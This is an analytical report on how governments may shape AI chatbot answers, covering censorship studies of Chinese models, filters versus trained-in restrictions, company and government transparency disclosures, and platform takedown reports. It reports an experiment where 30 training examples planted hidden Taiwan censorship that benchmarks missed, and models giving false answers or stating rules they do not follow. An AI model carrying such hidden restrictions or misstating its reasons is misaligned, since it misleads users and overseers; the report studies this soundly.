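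3. They ran the Llama 2 experiment described earlier, with extra training on state-scripted articles. In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written by the same team, the original model called China an autocratic country and the retrained one called it democratic.
4. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of the comparisons. For questions that did not concern China, the result was no different from chance.
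5. The team repeated the comparison with questions that real users had put to chatbots, and found the same pattern.
6. They extended it to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more models favoured its government in the local language over English.

Only the third study changes the training text and observes the effect. It may exaggerate that effect, because models respond more strongly to text they learned recently, and the team added the articles at the end of training. The country comparison is much broader, but it shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways, such as how much text exists in their language. The evidence is convincing mainly because the six studies have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion.

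Peer review took almost a year and a half, so the team also tested newer models. The pattern across countries was still clear with GPT-5.5. Solomon Messing (2026), another member of the team, reports a very strong correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the newer models. *Cross-National Audit* (2026), the team's description of the method, explains that the new tests, unlike the old ones, left out any question that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result omits a third of them, possibly the most sensitive ones.

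Other evidence points to post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small open models whose developers had released both the base and finished versions. They gave each model disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and measured which side it rated as more justified. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference about China, but the finished version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's country or region, though with so few families that count could still be due to chance.

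The two sets of results are compatible. Bladon and Bent accept that their forced choice between two countries may miss preferences that a base model has. All seven of their base models also leaned slightly further towards China when the prompt was in Chinese, as Waight and colleagues would predict. Controlled media may give a model a mild tilt in one language, and post-training may then strengthen, reverse or hide it. This matters for disclosure because the initial tilt can arise without anyone at the company deciding on it, whereas post-training involves decisions that the company can record.

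### Restrictions in the model and filters around it

Chinese models should be the easiest case for tracing a pattern to a government, because Chinese law openly requires political restrictions. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American ones between 0% and 2.8%. Some Chinese answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

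Pan and Xu then tested some innocent explanations. If the difference came only from training on censored Chinese text, switching to English should have removed most of it. Switching did lower refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just less capable, the gap should have been as large on less sensitive political topics, but it was much smaller.

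A more precise test changes only one detail of a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they concerned China, 24% when they concerned a foreign democracy and 28.5% when the place was fictional. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. Because only the place changed, general caution cannot explain the difference.

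The same models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 24% of requests that only expressed support. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors there worry more about collective action than about criticism. This makes the pattern look more like Chinese censorship in particular, although the models also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government.

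Counting only open refusals can miss much of the effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored but that other companies' models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China.

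None of this shows whether the restriction is in the model or in a filter around it. Liu and colleagues could not tell the two apart, but other researchers have found several ways to do so.

One way to check is to test a model outside its maker's app. Naseh and colleagues found that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 persist when users download the weights and run the model themselves, so at least part of the censorship is in the model. When asked a new set of questions on 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 of them. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of the prompts collected from R1. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored no more than 0.3%.

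The team also found that such a restriction takes little training. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores hardly changed, so the usual performance tests would not have revealed the restriction. But the censorship spread to other sensitive Chinese topics, so a tester might notice it without asking about Taiwan.

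Outside tests can sometimes show that a separate filter, rather than the model, withheld an answer. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied five Chinese chatbot services by intercepting the traffic between each app and the company's servers. The services sometimes sent a nearly complete answer to the user's device before blocking it, which showed that the model had answered and a separate program had removed the answer. Four of the services also blocked certain questions before answering, and they blocked exactly the same questions in all five rounds of testing. They blocked finished answers much less consistently. Of the 349 questions whose finished answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked every time. In tests in February 2025, the filters worked the same way for users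 in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, although a company could easily limit a filter to one country.

Sometimes testers can detect government influence by comparing a model's answers across access routes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 purely financial questions as "high risk" through its maker's own interface but answered all of them through a third-party service. Mentions of Chinese political leaders in the accompanying documents caused most of the study's refusals. A tester who used only one route would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

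Finally, researchers can examine a model's internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the finished model's internal activity on harmless text. The imitation carried over to most other subjects, but the two models still differed sharply on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure on Llama 2 produced no such difference. This suggests that Qwen's sensitivity to these topics arose in post-training, though the researchers do not conclude that anyone put it there deliberately.

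Most of these methods require downloadable weights or an app that leaks its own data. For closed models such as GPT and Claude, outsiders can at most switch off a cloud service's optional filters, as the Oversight Board did. They cannot compare the base model with the finished one or tell which filters the company still runs.

### Why a pattern does not reveal a request

Finding the stage at which a restriction arose does not show who wanted it. The four American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none about other places, a weaker version of the pattern in Chinese models. Chinese pressure on their developers is one possible reason, but the models may also have learned from news reports that organising a petition in China is dangerous. In Bladon and Bent's study, post-training also moved all three Western models against China, though no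 Western government is known to have requested this. Some refusals have no political cause. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), for example, counts an answer as a refusal when the model said it did not know the politician in question.

Even in China's case, the evidence of a link to the government depends heavily on documents. Pan and Xu cite the Chinese regulator's report on its 2025 enforcement campaign. The regulator reported that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies improved their blocking of political content. Pan and Xu's tests fit that account but do not prove it, and the researchers warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. They found that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested in a version that predated the 2023 rules, refused far less often than the others. But ChatGLM also has academic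 origins, which could equally explain the difference.

Even better tests could not show whether a government shaped a model's answers. Suppose a developer adds 30 training examples that teach a model to avoid criticising a king. The developer may have done this because an official asked it to, or because its own lawyers were nervous. If the examples and the rest of the training are the same in both cases, the model will be the same too, so no question put to it can reveal which happened. The evidence is in the company's emails and contracts and in the memories of its staff.

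The model's own explanation cannot fill this gap. In the Oversight Board's study, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Erdoğan, and its response read, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." The same model produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar general rule when it refused a flyer against Xi Jinping, but it also made the flyers against Trump and Charles. Neither model applied its stated rule to everyone, so those rules do not explain the refusals.

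A model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation. It has no record of why its developer chose particular training examples. When Gemini mentions Thailand's law against insulting the king, it may only be repeating an association from news reports, which often mention the king and the law together. A model can sometimes reproduce a real instruction or training document, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in 2025, but users could not be sure the text was genuine until Anthropic confirmed it.

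Outside tests are more useful for checking a company's own claims. If a developer claimed that its model treats political requests about every country alike, a result like the 86% and 24% that Liu and colleagues found would disprove the claim, whatever the reason for the difference.

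## What do AI companies and governments disclose now?

AI companies have made few claims about government requests, so outsiders have little to check. Most of the figures these companies publish concern demands for information about users.

### Demands for user data

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish half-yearly counts of government demands for user data, in similar categories. Non-content requests are for account details, such as a name or an email address. Content requests are for a copy of the conversation, including the model's responses, and do not require the company to change or remove anything. In an emergency request, officials ask for data without the usual legal process because someone may be killed or seriously hurt.

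| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January to June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 add up to 794 requests, compared with 37 two years earlier. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 309 requests, while Anthropic received 22 and handed over data in nine cases. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency obtained the legal authority to see it. Anthropic gives only a range, 0 to 99, for the American national-security demands it received in 2024.

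These counts don't measure government influence on the models' answers. If a government persuaded OpenAI to retrain ChatGPT to avoid criticising a king, every number in the table would stay the same.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish other large figures. For example, Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal. But the hub has no category for content-restriction or behaviour requests, and OpenAI's page has no figure for either.

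### OpenAI's policy on removing content

OpenAI's policy on user data includes a short section on government requests to restrict content. It requires officials to write from a government email address, explain the legal basis of the demand and identify the content precisely (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI then considers, among other things, whether the content breaks its own rules, the legal basis of the demand, and how the demand could affect the human rights of the people concerned, before deciding whether to remove the content and how much of it.

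OpenAI makes a weaker promise to notify users about government requests to remove content than about requests for user data. It commits to notifying a person before giving their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. For content removal requests, it only reserves the right to notify users, so it can choose never to do so.

The policy is also written for content that already exists. Officials who want ChatGPT to stop discussing a subject cannot identify the content, because ChatGPT has not produced it yet. OpenAI's online portal for governments has the same limitation. It offers one path for content removal, another for user data, and a free-form "Quick Question" box for general enquiries. An official could use that box to request a change in ChatGPT's behaviour, but OpenAI has no separate category for counting such requests.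 A request made in a meeting or a contract negotiation might not go through the portal.

### The European reports

The European Union requires companies to publish some of this information. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, providers must report the orders they receive from member states' authorities.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received no such orders in 2025. The report covers ChatGPT, its web search function, the customised chatbots called GPTs, the first version of the video generator Sora, and a developer forum. It therefore provides an actual count, zero, of content-restriction requests about a chatbot in one large market.

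That zero covers only binding orders to act against illegal content or to provide information, issued under two articles of the Act. It excludes suggestions from officials and anything from a government outside the EU. It also doesn't rule out requests for user data from European police, since OpenAI refers readers to its separate user-data reports for those.

The corresponding overview, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall within the Act. The figures are in separate templates, and the overview does not give the number of orders. Anthropic says the official format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". This is plausible, because the templates suit companies that host other people's posts and sometimes remove them.

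In its overview, Anthropic explains that it uses a constitution and feedback from human trainers to teach Claude to avoid harmful and illegal content. But it presents this as background and notes that these protections also apply to parts of the service outside the Act. If Anthropic changed the constitution at a government's request, the change would not be content moderation, so the company would have no obvious place to record it in the templates.

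### Google, Meta and Microsoft

The older technology companies were counting government demands long before they released today's chatbots. Google publishes the number of removal requests it receives in each six-month period. The count includes terms-of-service requests, in which officials ask the company to check whether content breaks Google's guidelines. Google publishes user-data demands separately, and in its *Requests for User Information FAQs* it says it aims to make those figures comprehensive. Its *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 has a section on orders from member states.

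These reports show that a company can sort many requests. Maynard's *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* presents the removal data in a dashboard that covers 160 countries, 42 Google products and 22 stated reasons. Maynard was a main author of the Greater China part of Google's report for ten years. A breakdown by product can include requests about Gemini's existing answers. A demand that Gemini avoid a subject in future fits less well because there is no specific content to remove.

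Meta and Microsoft also publish counts of government demands for user data and demands to restrict content. Readers can't tell from these company-wide totals whether any demands involved a chatbot unless the company lists the chatbot separately. Otherwise, an order to hide a Facebook post and an order to change an answer from Meta AI would look the same in the count.

### OpenAI's promise to mark omissions

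OpenAI has also promised something close to the user notice that the Oversight Board wants. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out rules for versions of ChatGPT adapted to particular countries. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must say in its answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI will also mark anything it adds. For example, if a country has a law against insulting the king, a user there might read that ChatGPT left out criticism of the monarchy because of that law.

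OpenAI also promises that localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts". Taken literally, this promise would rule out many omissions that the first promise only requires OpenAI to mark. For example, leaving out all criticism of a king would change the balance of facts, even if OpenAI told the user about the omission.

The promises apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so a bank that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model does not have to pass on any notice. The promise about omissions also covers only legal requirements, which excludes a minister's angry post on social media and may exclude a term in a contract with a government.

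Keeping the promise would also be much easier for restrictions applied by a filter than for those trained into the model. When a filter blocks part of an answer, the software can record which rule applied and display a notice. But if OpenAI trained the model to avoid a subject, no program would detect the omission, so OpenAI would also have to train the model to produce the notice. Users would then depend on the model's explanation of its own behaviour, and such explanations proved unreliable in the Oversight Board's tests.

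OpenAI's announcement includes no example of a notice. The one pilot it describes, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adds the local curriculum and teaching methods, so OpenAI has little reason to leave anything out. Brazil's 2026 general elections were a better test, because Brazilian rules restricted what a chatbot could tell voters.

### Brazil's election rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes detailed election rules and judges election disputes. Its binding rules for 2026 included a behaviour request, which required providers to stop chatbots from favouring a candidate or party, or recommending how to vote.

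The court also required companies to explain how they would comply. TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) set the terms for compliance plans. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?* reports that the duty applied to platforms with more than five million users in Brazil, with a deadline of 16 August.

On that day OpenAI filed a 74-page plan, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), which describes how the company uses several layers of safeguards, rather than a single election filter, to keep ChatGPT neutral. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to follow the Model Spec, under which the model should not take political sides or try to manipulate anyone's political views. The company's usage policies forbid customers from mass-producing campaign messages or discouraging people from voting. Technical enforcement is a further layer. Products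 that other companies build on OpenAI's models are outside the plan's main scope.

This document comes closer than any other that companies now publish to a public account of how a developer responded to a government's demand about AI answers. Anyone who reads Portuguese can compare the court's rule with OpenAI's description of its response, including the part about training.

Much of the detail is still secret. The court allows two versions of each plan. The public version must list each measure, describe it in plain language, name the legal duty behind it and give a summary figure for its results. Only the court sees the full technical details, the detailed performance data and the results of attempts to break the safeguards. OpenAI argues that publishing the rest could help people get around its controls and expose trade secrets. It also removed its internal procedure for handling court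 orders from the public version, along with the deadlines and priority it gives to complaints from political parties.

The plan's promise to mark omissions may also not cover every omission the law requires. Suppose a Brazilian asks ChatGPT which candidate to vote for, and it declines. Brazilian law requires that refusal, but OpenAI's general rules also require ChatGPT to stay neutral everywhere. OpenAI could therefore treat the refusal as its own policy and show no legal notice. The same could happen whenever a government demands something that a company already does or is willing to adopt as a general rule.

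The court publishes the public version of OpenAI's plan on its website. It also published X's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), under a file name that mentions Grok. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Dourado welcomed the detailed information but saw the court's capacity to track every plan as a challenge. The companies wrote these plans before the vote, so the plans cannot show which orders the court later sent or how the companies responded.

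Contact between the court and AI companies was still at an early stage. An official told Courthouse News that the court had had memorandums of understanding with social media platforms since 2018 but nothing comparable with OpenAI, and that an agreement would probably not be ready for this election. An agreement could speed up the handling of unlawful content, but it would also give officials a regular channel for requests that fall short of an order, so its terms would be worth publishing too.

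### What the main transparency ranking measures

Companies also respond to rankings, and the best-known ranking of AI developers' openness does not test directly for government influence on answers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the team had replaced many indicators and made several harder to meet. No indicator is devoted to government requests to change a model's answers, but a few come close. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the part of the project that covers OpenAI, gives these scores for the company's o3 model:

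| Indicator | What the developer should disclose | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for data generation | Its instructions to the people who write training examples | 0 | Not disclosed |
| Government use | Its five largest government contracts | 0 | Not disclosed |
| Model behaviours | What the model may, may sometimes and may never do | 1 | The Model Spec covers this |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions for at least one product | 0 | Not disclosed |
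| Regional policy variations | How its usage or behaviour rules differ between regions | 1 | OpenAI stated that its usage policies do not vary |

The last indicator is the most relevant. The Index team's hypothetical example of a good answer is a company stating that its model leaves out certain political content in the EU to comply with local election laws, which is very close to what an AI disclosure scheme would need. OpenAI earned the point by stating that its usage policies were the same everywhere. By August 2026, its Brazilian plan allowed some kinds of campaign work only where they did not break Brazilian election law, so the same statement would no longer be complete.

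A developer can also earn the point for model behaviours by publishing a rule without revealing who wanted it. If OpenAI had added a line to the Model Spec at a government's suggestion, publishing the line would have earned the point. The indicator on government contracts also allows a developer to omit a contract if a confidentiality agreement covers its existence.

There is less evidence on xAI and DeepSeek. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and xAI 14, the joint lowest score. Neither company submitted a report, so the researchers collected what information they could find. Microsoft was not among the 13 companies scored. It is unclear whether xAI or DeepSeek publishes any count of government requests about its chatbot. Even if DeepSeek published one, it would not cover China's general rules.

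### Asking governments directly

Governments could disclose these contacts themselves. They publish their general rules, such as China's training standard and the American contract conditions, but their contacts with individual companies are much harder to find. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Oversight Board, describes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* the Board's attempt to find them through freedom of information laws.

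In 2026 the Board wrote to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It used social media companies' transparency reports to identify governments that might also be contacting AI companies, then chose countries where information requests were practical. It asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to do any of the following:

- obtain users' prompts, or combined data about prompts
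- obtain the answers that models gave to users
- have a model produce, or not produce, specific information, including images, audio and video
- have a model promote, or avoid, particular opinions or factual claims

The first two questions are about user-data requests, and the last two are mainly about behaviour requests. The Board also asked for the legal basis of any requests, with figures and examples. None of the 16 agencies provided the information.

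| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No such information, or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil, Germany's Federal Network Agency, three Indian ministries, and Britain's Home Office and media regulator Ofcom |
| Too costly to answer | Britain's technology department, which did not reply when the Board narrowed its request |
| Would neither confirm nor deny | London's Metropolitan Police, which also said that it had no relevant policy |
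| Commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property | India's Election Commission, which confirmed its refusal on appeal |
| No formal response | South Africa's communications department |

The police refused on several grounds, including national security and possible harm to the detection of crime. Those are understandable reasons not to disclose whose chats officers have read, but it is much less clear how disclosing a request that a chatbot promote a certain opinion would harm a criminal investigation. The Election Commission's grounds are also puzzling. It cited trade secrets, which agencies normally invoke to protect documents they hold, but its reply does not confirm that it holds any.

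The most common response, that the agency has no information, is the hardest to interpret. It may mean that nobody at the agency ever contacted an AI company, or that somebody did but kept no record, which is likely when a minister complains by telephone. The records may also exist in separate case files, with no central log that staff can search when they answer information requests. The British technology department's objection to the scale and complexity of the request would fit this last explanation.

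India gives a reason for caution, because the reply from its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology left out a demand that was already public. The ministry was one of the agencies that reported having no information or no relevant policy. Yet it had issued the advisories of March 2024, and in January 2026 it had sent X the notice telling it to stop Grok's sexualised images. The Board's third question seems to cover that notice. The ministry may have classed X as a social network rather than an AI company, or its reply may have meant only that it had no relevant policy.

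In Brazil the Board asked the Supreme Federal Court, the federal police, the data protection authority, the justice ministry, the president's communications office and the federal prosecutors. It did not ask the electoral court, which had written binding rules on what chatbots could tell voters.

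## What have platform transparency reports revealed, and what have they missed?

Search and social media companies publish far more about government requests than the agencies that make them do. Their reports have exposed demands to hide news, satire and political criticism. But the totals leave out many requests and are easy to misread.

### How to read an entry

According to Meta's *Case studies*, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator asked the company in August 2026 to restrict 183 Instagram accounts, Facebook pages and Facebook profiles. The regulator cited an order from the public prosecutor, based on Article 6 of the country's Anti-Cybercrime Law. The material included political satire, reporting on regional conflicts and posts that offended religious sensitivities, some of it from media and civil-society organisations. Meta risked criminal liability and fines if it refused. It removed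 92 items for breaking its own Community Standards, restricted the other 91 in Saudi Arabia, and notified the users whose items it had restricted.

This entry gives the country, the agency, the legal basis, the number of items and the action. A reader can also work out a compliance rate, the share of a government's demands that the company met. The rate depends on what the reader counts, as a second case from the same month helps to show. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to overseas political organisations and activists. Meta found no breach of its own rules but temporarily restricted 23 of them in Vietnam, and took no action on the rest. Meta does not say how many separate demands Vietnam made, so the table lists them as one.

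| | Saudi Arabia | Vietnam | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Accounts, pages and profiles named | 183 | 100 | 283 |
| Removed under Meta's own rules | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Restricted in the country | 91 | 23 | 114 |
| Left alone | 0 | 77 | 77 |

Meta's compliance rate can correctly be reported as 100%, 73% or 40%, depending on what is counted. Meta complied at least partly with every government request, so its rate by request is 100%. It acted on 206 of the 283 items, so its rate by item is 73%. If only restrictions under local law count, the rate is 40%.

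Items vary in size too. An account with thousands of posts can appear in a report as one item, just as a single post can. In *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*, Meta counts a post that it hides in five countries as five restrictions.

Whether a report counts requests or the blogs named in them can even change which government looks most active. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, received 171 takedown requests about the site in the first half of 2025. Russia made 97 of them but named only 79 blogs. South Korea made 24 and named 3,510 blogs, 87% of all the blogs named.

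### From Google's first map to a European duty

Google's first release covered the second half of 2009 and mapped the requests by country. According to ITPro's *Google reveals UK's censorship and snooping demands*, Britain had made 59 removal requests, and Google had granted three-quarters of them. Google already displayed a message when it removed search results, and its chief legal officer, David Drummond, presented the totals as a further step toward transparency.

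Twitter published its first transparency report in 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *Twitter can now censor tweets nationally, rather than globally* (2012) explains that in January of that year, the company had gained the ability to withhold a post in one country instead of having to block it worldwide. This limited the effect of a national law to that country and gave Twitter a clear event to record. Twitter later changed its notices so that users could see whether a legal demand, such as a court order, was the reason a post was missing, as Madhyamam's *Twitter to tell when local law demands blocking content, account* reports.

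The European Union has since made part of this practice compulsory through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to report twice a year. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, moved to annual reporting because of the Act, according to its *2025 Transparency Reports* (2026). It published the compulsory report in February 2026, using the EU's new template, and planned a separate report for later that spring with worldwide figures and data that the Act does not require.

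A compulsory report can be very narrow. X (formerly Twitter) must also report under an EU regulation on terrorist content. Its *TERREG Report 2025* lists 3 accounts and 12 posts removed after official orders for the whole year.

### Recent figures from Google and Meta

Google received 40,239 government requests to remove a total of 604,741 items in the first half of 2024, up from 950 requests for 8,351 items in the first half of 2011, according to its *Government requests to remove content*. National security was the most common reason for the 2024 requests (11,886), followed by copyright (8,740).

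Google's count of government requests includes court orders, even those not addressed to Google, so it covers ordinary legal disputes between private parties, such as those over copyright. In one of Google's examples, a law firm sent it 15 court orders about copyright and asked it to remove 104 web addresses from its Australian search results. In another, French courts ordered Google to block sites that showed sports matches without permission. These requests count towards the same total as a ministry's attempt to silence a critic.

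Confusing requests with items can greatly change the apparent trend. The data site Voronoi (2026) compares about 25,000 "items" in the first half of 2025 with roughly 1,000 "requests" in early 2011, but Google's own figures for 2011 suggest that both numbers are requests. If so, the number of requests fell by more than a third in a year, whereas treating the 25,000 as items would imply that the number of items fell by 96%.

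Meta's totals are even harder to interpret. Meta restricted more than 84.6 million items under local law in the second half of 2024 and 35 million in the first half of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. The total for the second half of 2025 was over 27 million, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This drop of about two-thirds within a year may not mean that government censorship on Facebook and Instagram fell by as much.

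Almost all of these restrictions come from an Indonesian law that requires Meta to block gambling content automatically. Meta's *Indonesia* counts over 27 million restrictions there in the second half of 2025. Only about 24,000 of them, less than 0.1%, followed reports from the communications ministry. The worldwide total fell because there were fewer automatic gambling blocks. If Vietnam had doubled its demands against dissidents in the same period, the total would not have noticeably changed.

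### X after the sale

Twitter published detailed reports before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. The South China Morning Post reported that Twitter received 43,387 legal demands naming 196,878 accounts in the first half of 2021. The Express Tribune reported that Twitter withheld or removed at least some content in response to 54% of the demands.

The last report before the sale covered the second half of 2021. The next one appeared in September 2024 and covered the first half of that year, according to Quartz, so there was no regular report for 2022 or 2023. After the 2024 report came out, The Washington Times (2024) put X's compliance with removal requests at nearly 71%.

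The increase does not prove that X became more willing to comply with governments, though it is awkward for an owner who campaigns for free speech. X's compliance rate combines accounts withheld, posts withheld and accounts on which it acted under its own terms of service, so the rate would rise if governments reported more content that breaks X's rules anyway. The two missing years also make it impossible to tell whether the change was sudden or began before the sale.

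In September 2026 X began telling individual users, through a tool called Under the Hood, whether it had limited the visibility of their posts because of local law. *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can see in which country a post was withheld. *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (Begeek, 2026) reports that an account must be more than a year old and have published at least ten posts in the past month, and that the results arrive in a dense data file. The posting requirement would exclude dissidents who post rarely.

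### What the public learned

Transparency reports have revealed facts that the public would probably not have learned otherwise. In 2012 Google disclosed that Spanish regulators had asked it to remove 270 links to blogs and newspaper articles critical of public figures, and that it had refused. Bloom's *Google Reports 'Alarming Rise' in Censorship Requests* quotes Dorothy Chou, a Google policy analyst, who said the company had hoped that requests to remove political content were an aberration, but had learned from two years of data that they were not and that some came from Western democracies.

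A long series of figures can also help readers notice sudden changes. Google received 1,436 requests citing national security in the first half of 2016 and 9,994 in the second half. The figures do not explain the increase, but a journalist can use them to decide what to investigate.

A written example is sometimes more informative than any total. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta adjust the algorithms of its social network Threads so that fewer people would see posts about a 2025 traffic incident. The ministry could have blocked Threads in Vietnam if Meta refused. Meta removed certain topics from a list of trending subjects in Vietnam, but users could still find the posts through search and in their feeds.

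Of Meta's recent examples, this is the closest to a behaviour request. The ministry wanted a system to treat a subject differently, including in future posts. Meta's main count measures content it restricted, and Meta left the posts themselves in place. The public knows about the demand because Meta chose to describe it in words.

These disclosures all depend on the company's honesty and choice of examples. Google warns that the requests it highlights are not comprehensive, and readers usually cannot check a summary against the original order.

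### Whether anyone behaved differently

The evidence that reports change behaviour is much weaker. Google published its figures throughout the period when requests rose 42-fold, so publicity did not stop governments from asking. It may still have slowed the increase, since the amount of material online also grew enormously. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how many requests governments would have made without the reports. That is very difficult because the reports are the main record of requests, so few figures exist from before companies began to publish.

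A fall in the number of reported demands would also be hard to interpret. Officials who disliked the publicity might make fewer demands, or might make the same ones by telephone.

Bangladesh is an example of what a transparency report can and cannot do. The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025) drew on Google's figures, which showed that the requests covered 1,023 items. In response, the government said publicly that it had not asked for the removal of news, commentary or posts unless they involved misinformation or propaganda, which gave critics a statement to test. Requests had fallen from 337 a year earlier, but a different government was in power then, which could explain the fall just as well as fear of publicity.

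The evidence that companies changed their reporting is clearer. Twitter's early figures covered legal requests that ended in content being withheld or in no action. *Providing more transparency into legal requests to remove content* announced that Twitter would also include requests that ended in removal under its terms of service. This made the report more complete but did not necessarily make Twitter more willing to resist a government. X's higher compliance rate in 2024 suggests that a company can publish its figures and still comply more often.

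### Whether readers can compare companies

Google, Meta and X each publish a worldwide count, but they count different things.

| | Google | Meta | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main units | Requests, and the items they name | Restrictions, counted separately for each country | Legal demands, and the accounts they name |
| Includes demands the company refused? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Includes removals under the company's own rules? | Yes | No | Yes |
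| Recent worldwide figure | 40,239 requests, January to June 2024 | Over 27 million restrictions, July to December 2025 | Action on nearly 71% of requests, January to June 2024 |

The bottom row is not a sound basis for ranking the three companies. Meta's figure is hundreds of times Google's because of gambling content in Indonesia, and Meta's main total omits the demands it rejected, so readers cannot use it to calculate a compliance rate. Comparing a single company's figures over time is safer. Maynard points out that Google's site shows one period at a time, and built the separate dashboard partly to make trends visible.

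The EU's reports are easier to compare. *Transparency Data* (Maynard) combines the reports for the second half of 2025 from Google, X, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and AliExpress in a single view that includes government orders. But the common format covers only some government demands. In the first half of 2021, Japan, Russia, Turkey, India and South Korea made 95% of the legal demands that Twitter received. None of these countries is in the EU, so a report limited to orders from member states would have left out all of these demands.

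### Requests that cite the company's rules

The most important difference in the table concerns Meta's own rules. When a government reports a post, Meta restricts it under local law only if it does not break the Community Standards. If it does, Meta removes it and leaves it out of the local-law count, so only 91 of the 183 Saudi items belong in that count. The other 92 were removed, which is harsher because removal takes an item offline for everyone, while a restriction hides it in one country.

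Officials who report content as a violation of a platform's terms of service do not need to cite a law. Several governments have set up internet referral units, police or other state teams that look for harmful content and report it to platforms in this way. Britain's counter-terrorism police and Europol, the EU's police agency, both run one. The units need no court order, and if the company agrees with a request, the user has no official ruling to challenge.

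Many removals of this kind are uncontroversial. For example, after requests from an Australian anti-scam centre, Google suspended an advertising account and three Gmail accounts for breaking its policies. But a police force that dislikes a song or a ministry that dislikes a newspaper can make the same kind of request, and company rules on violence or hate speech are often vague enough to justify the removal.

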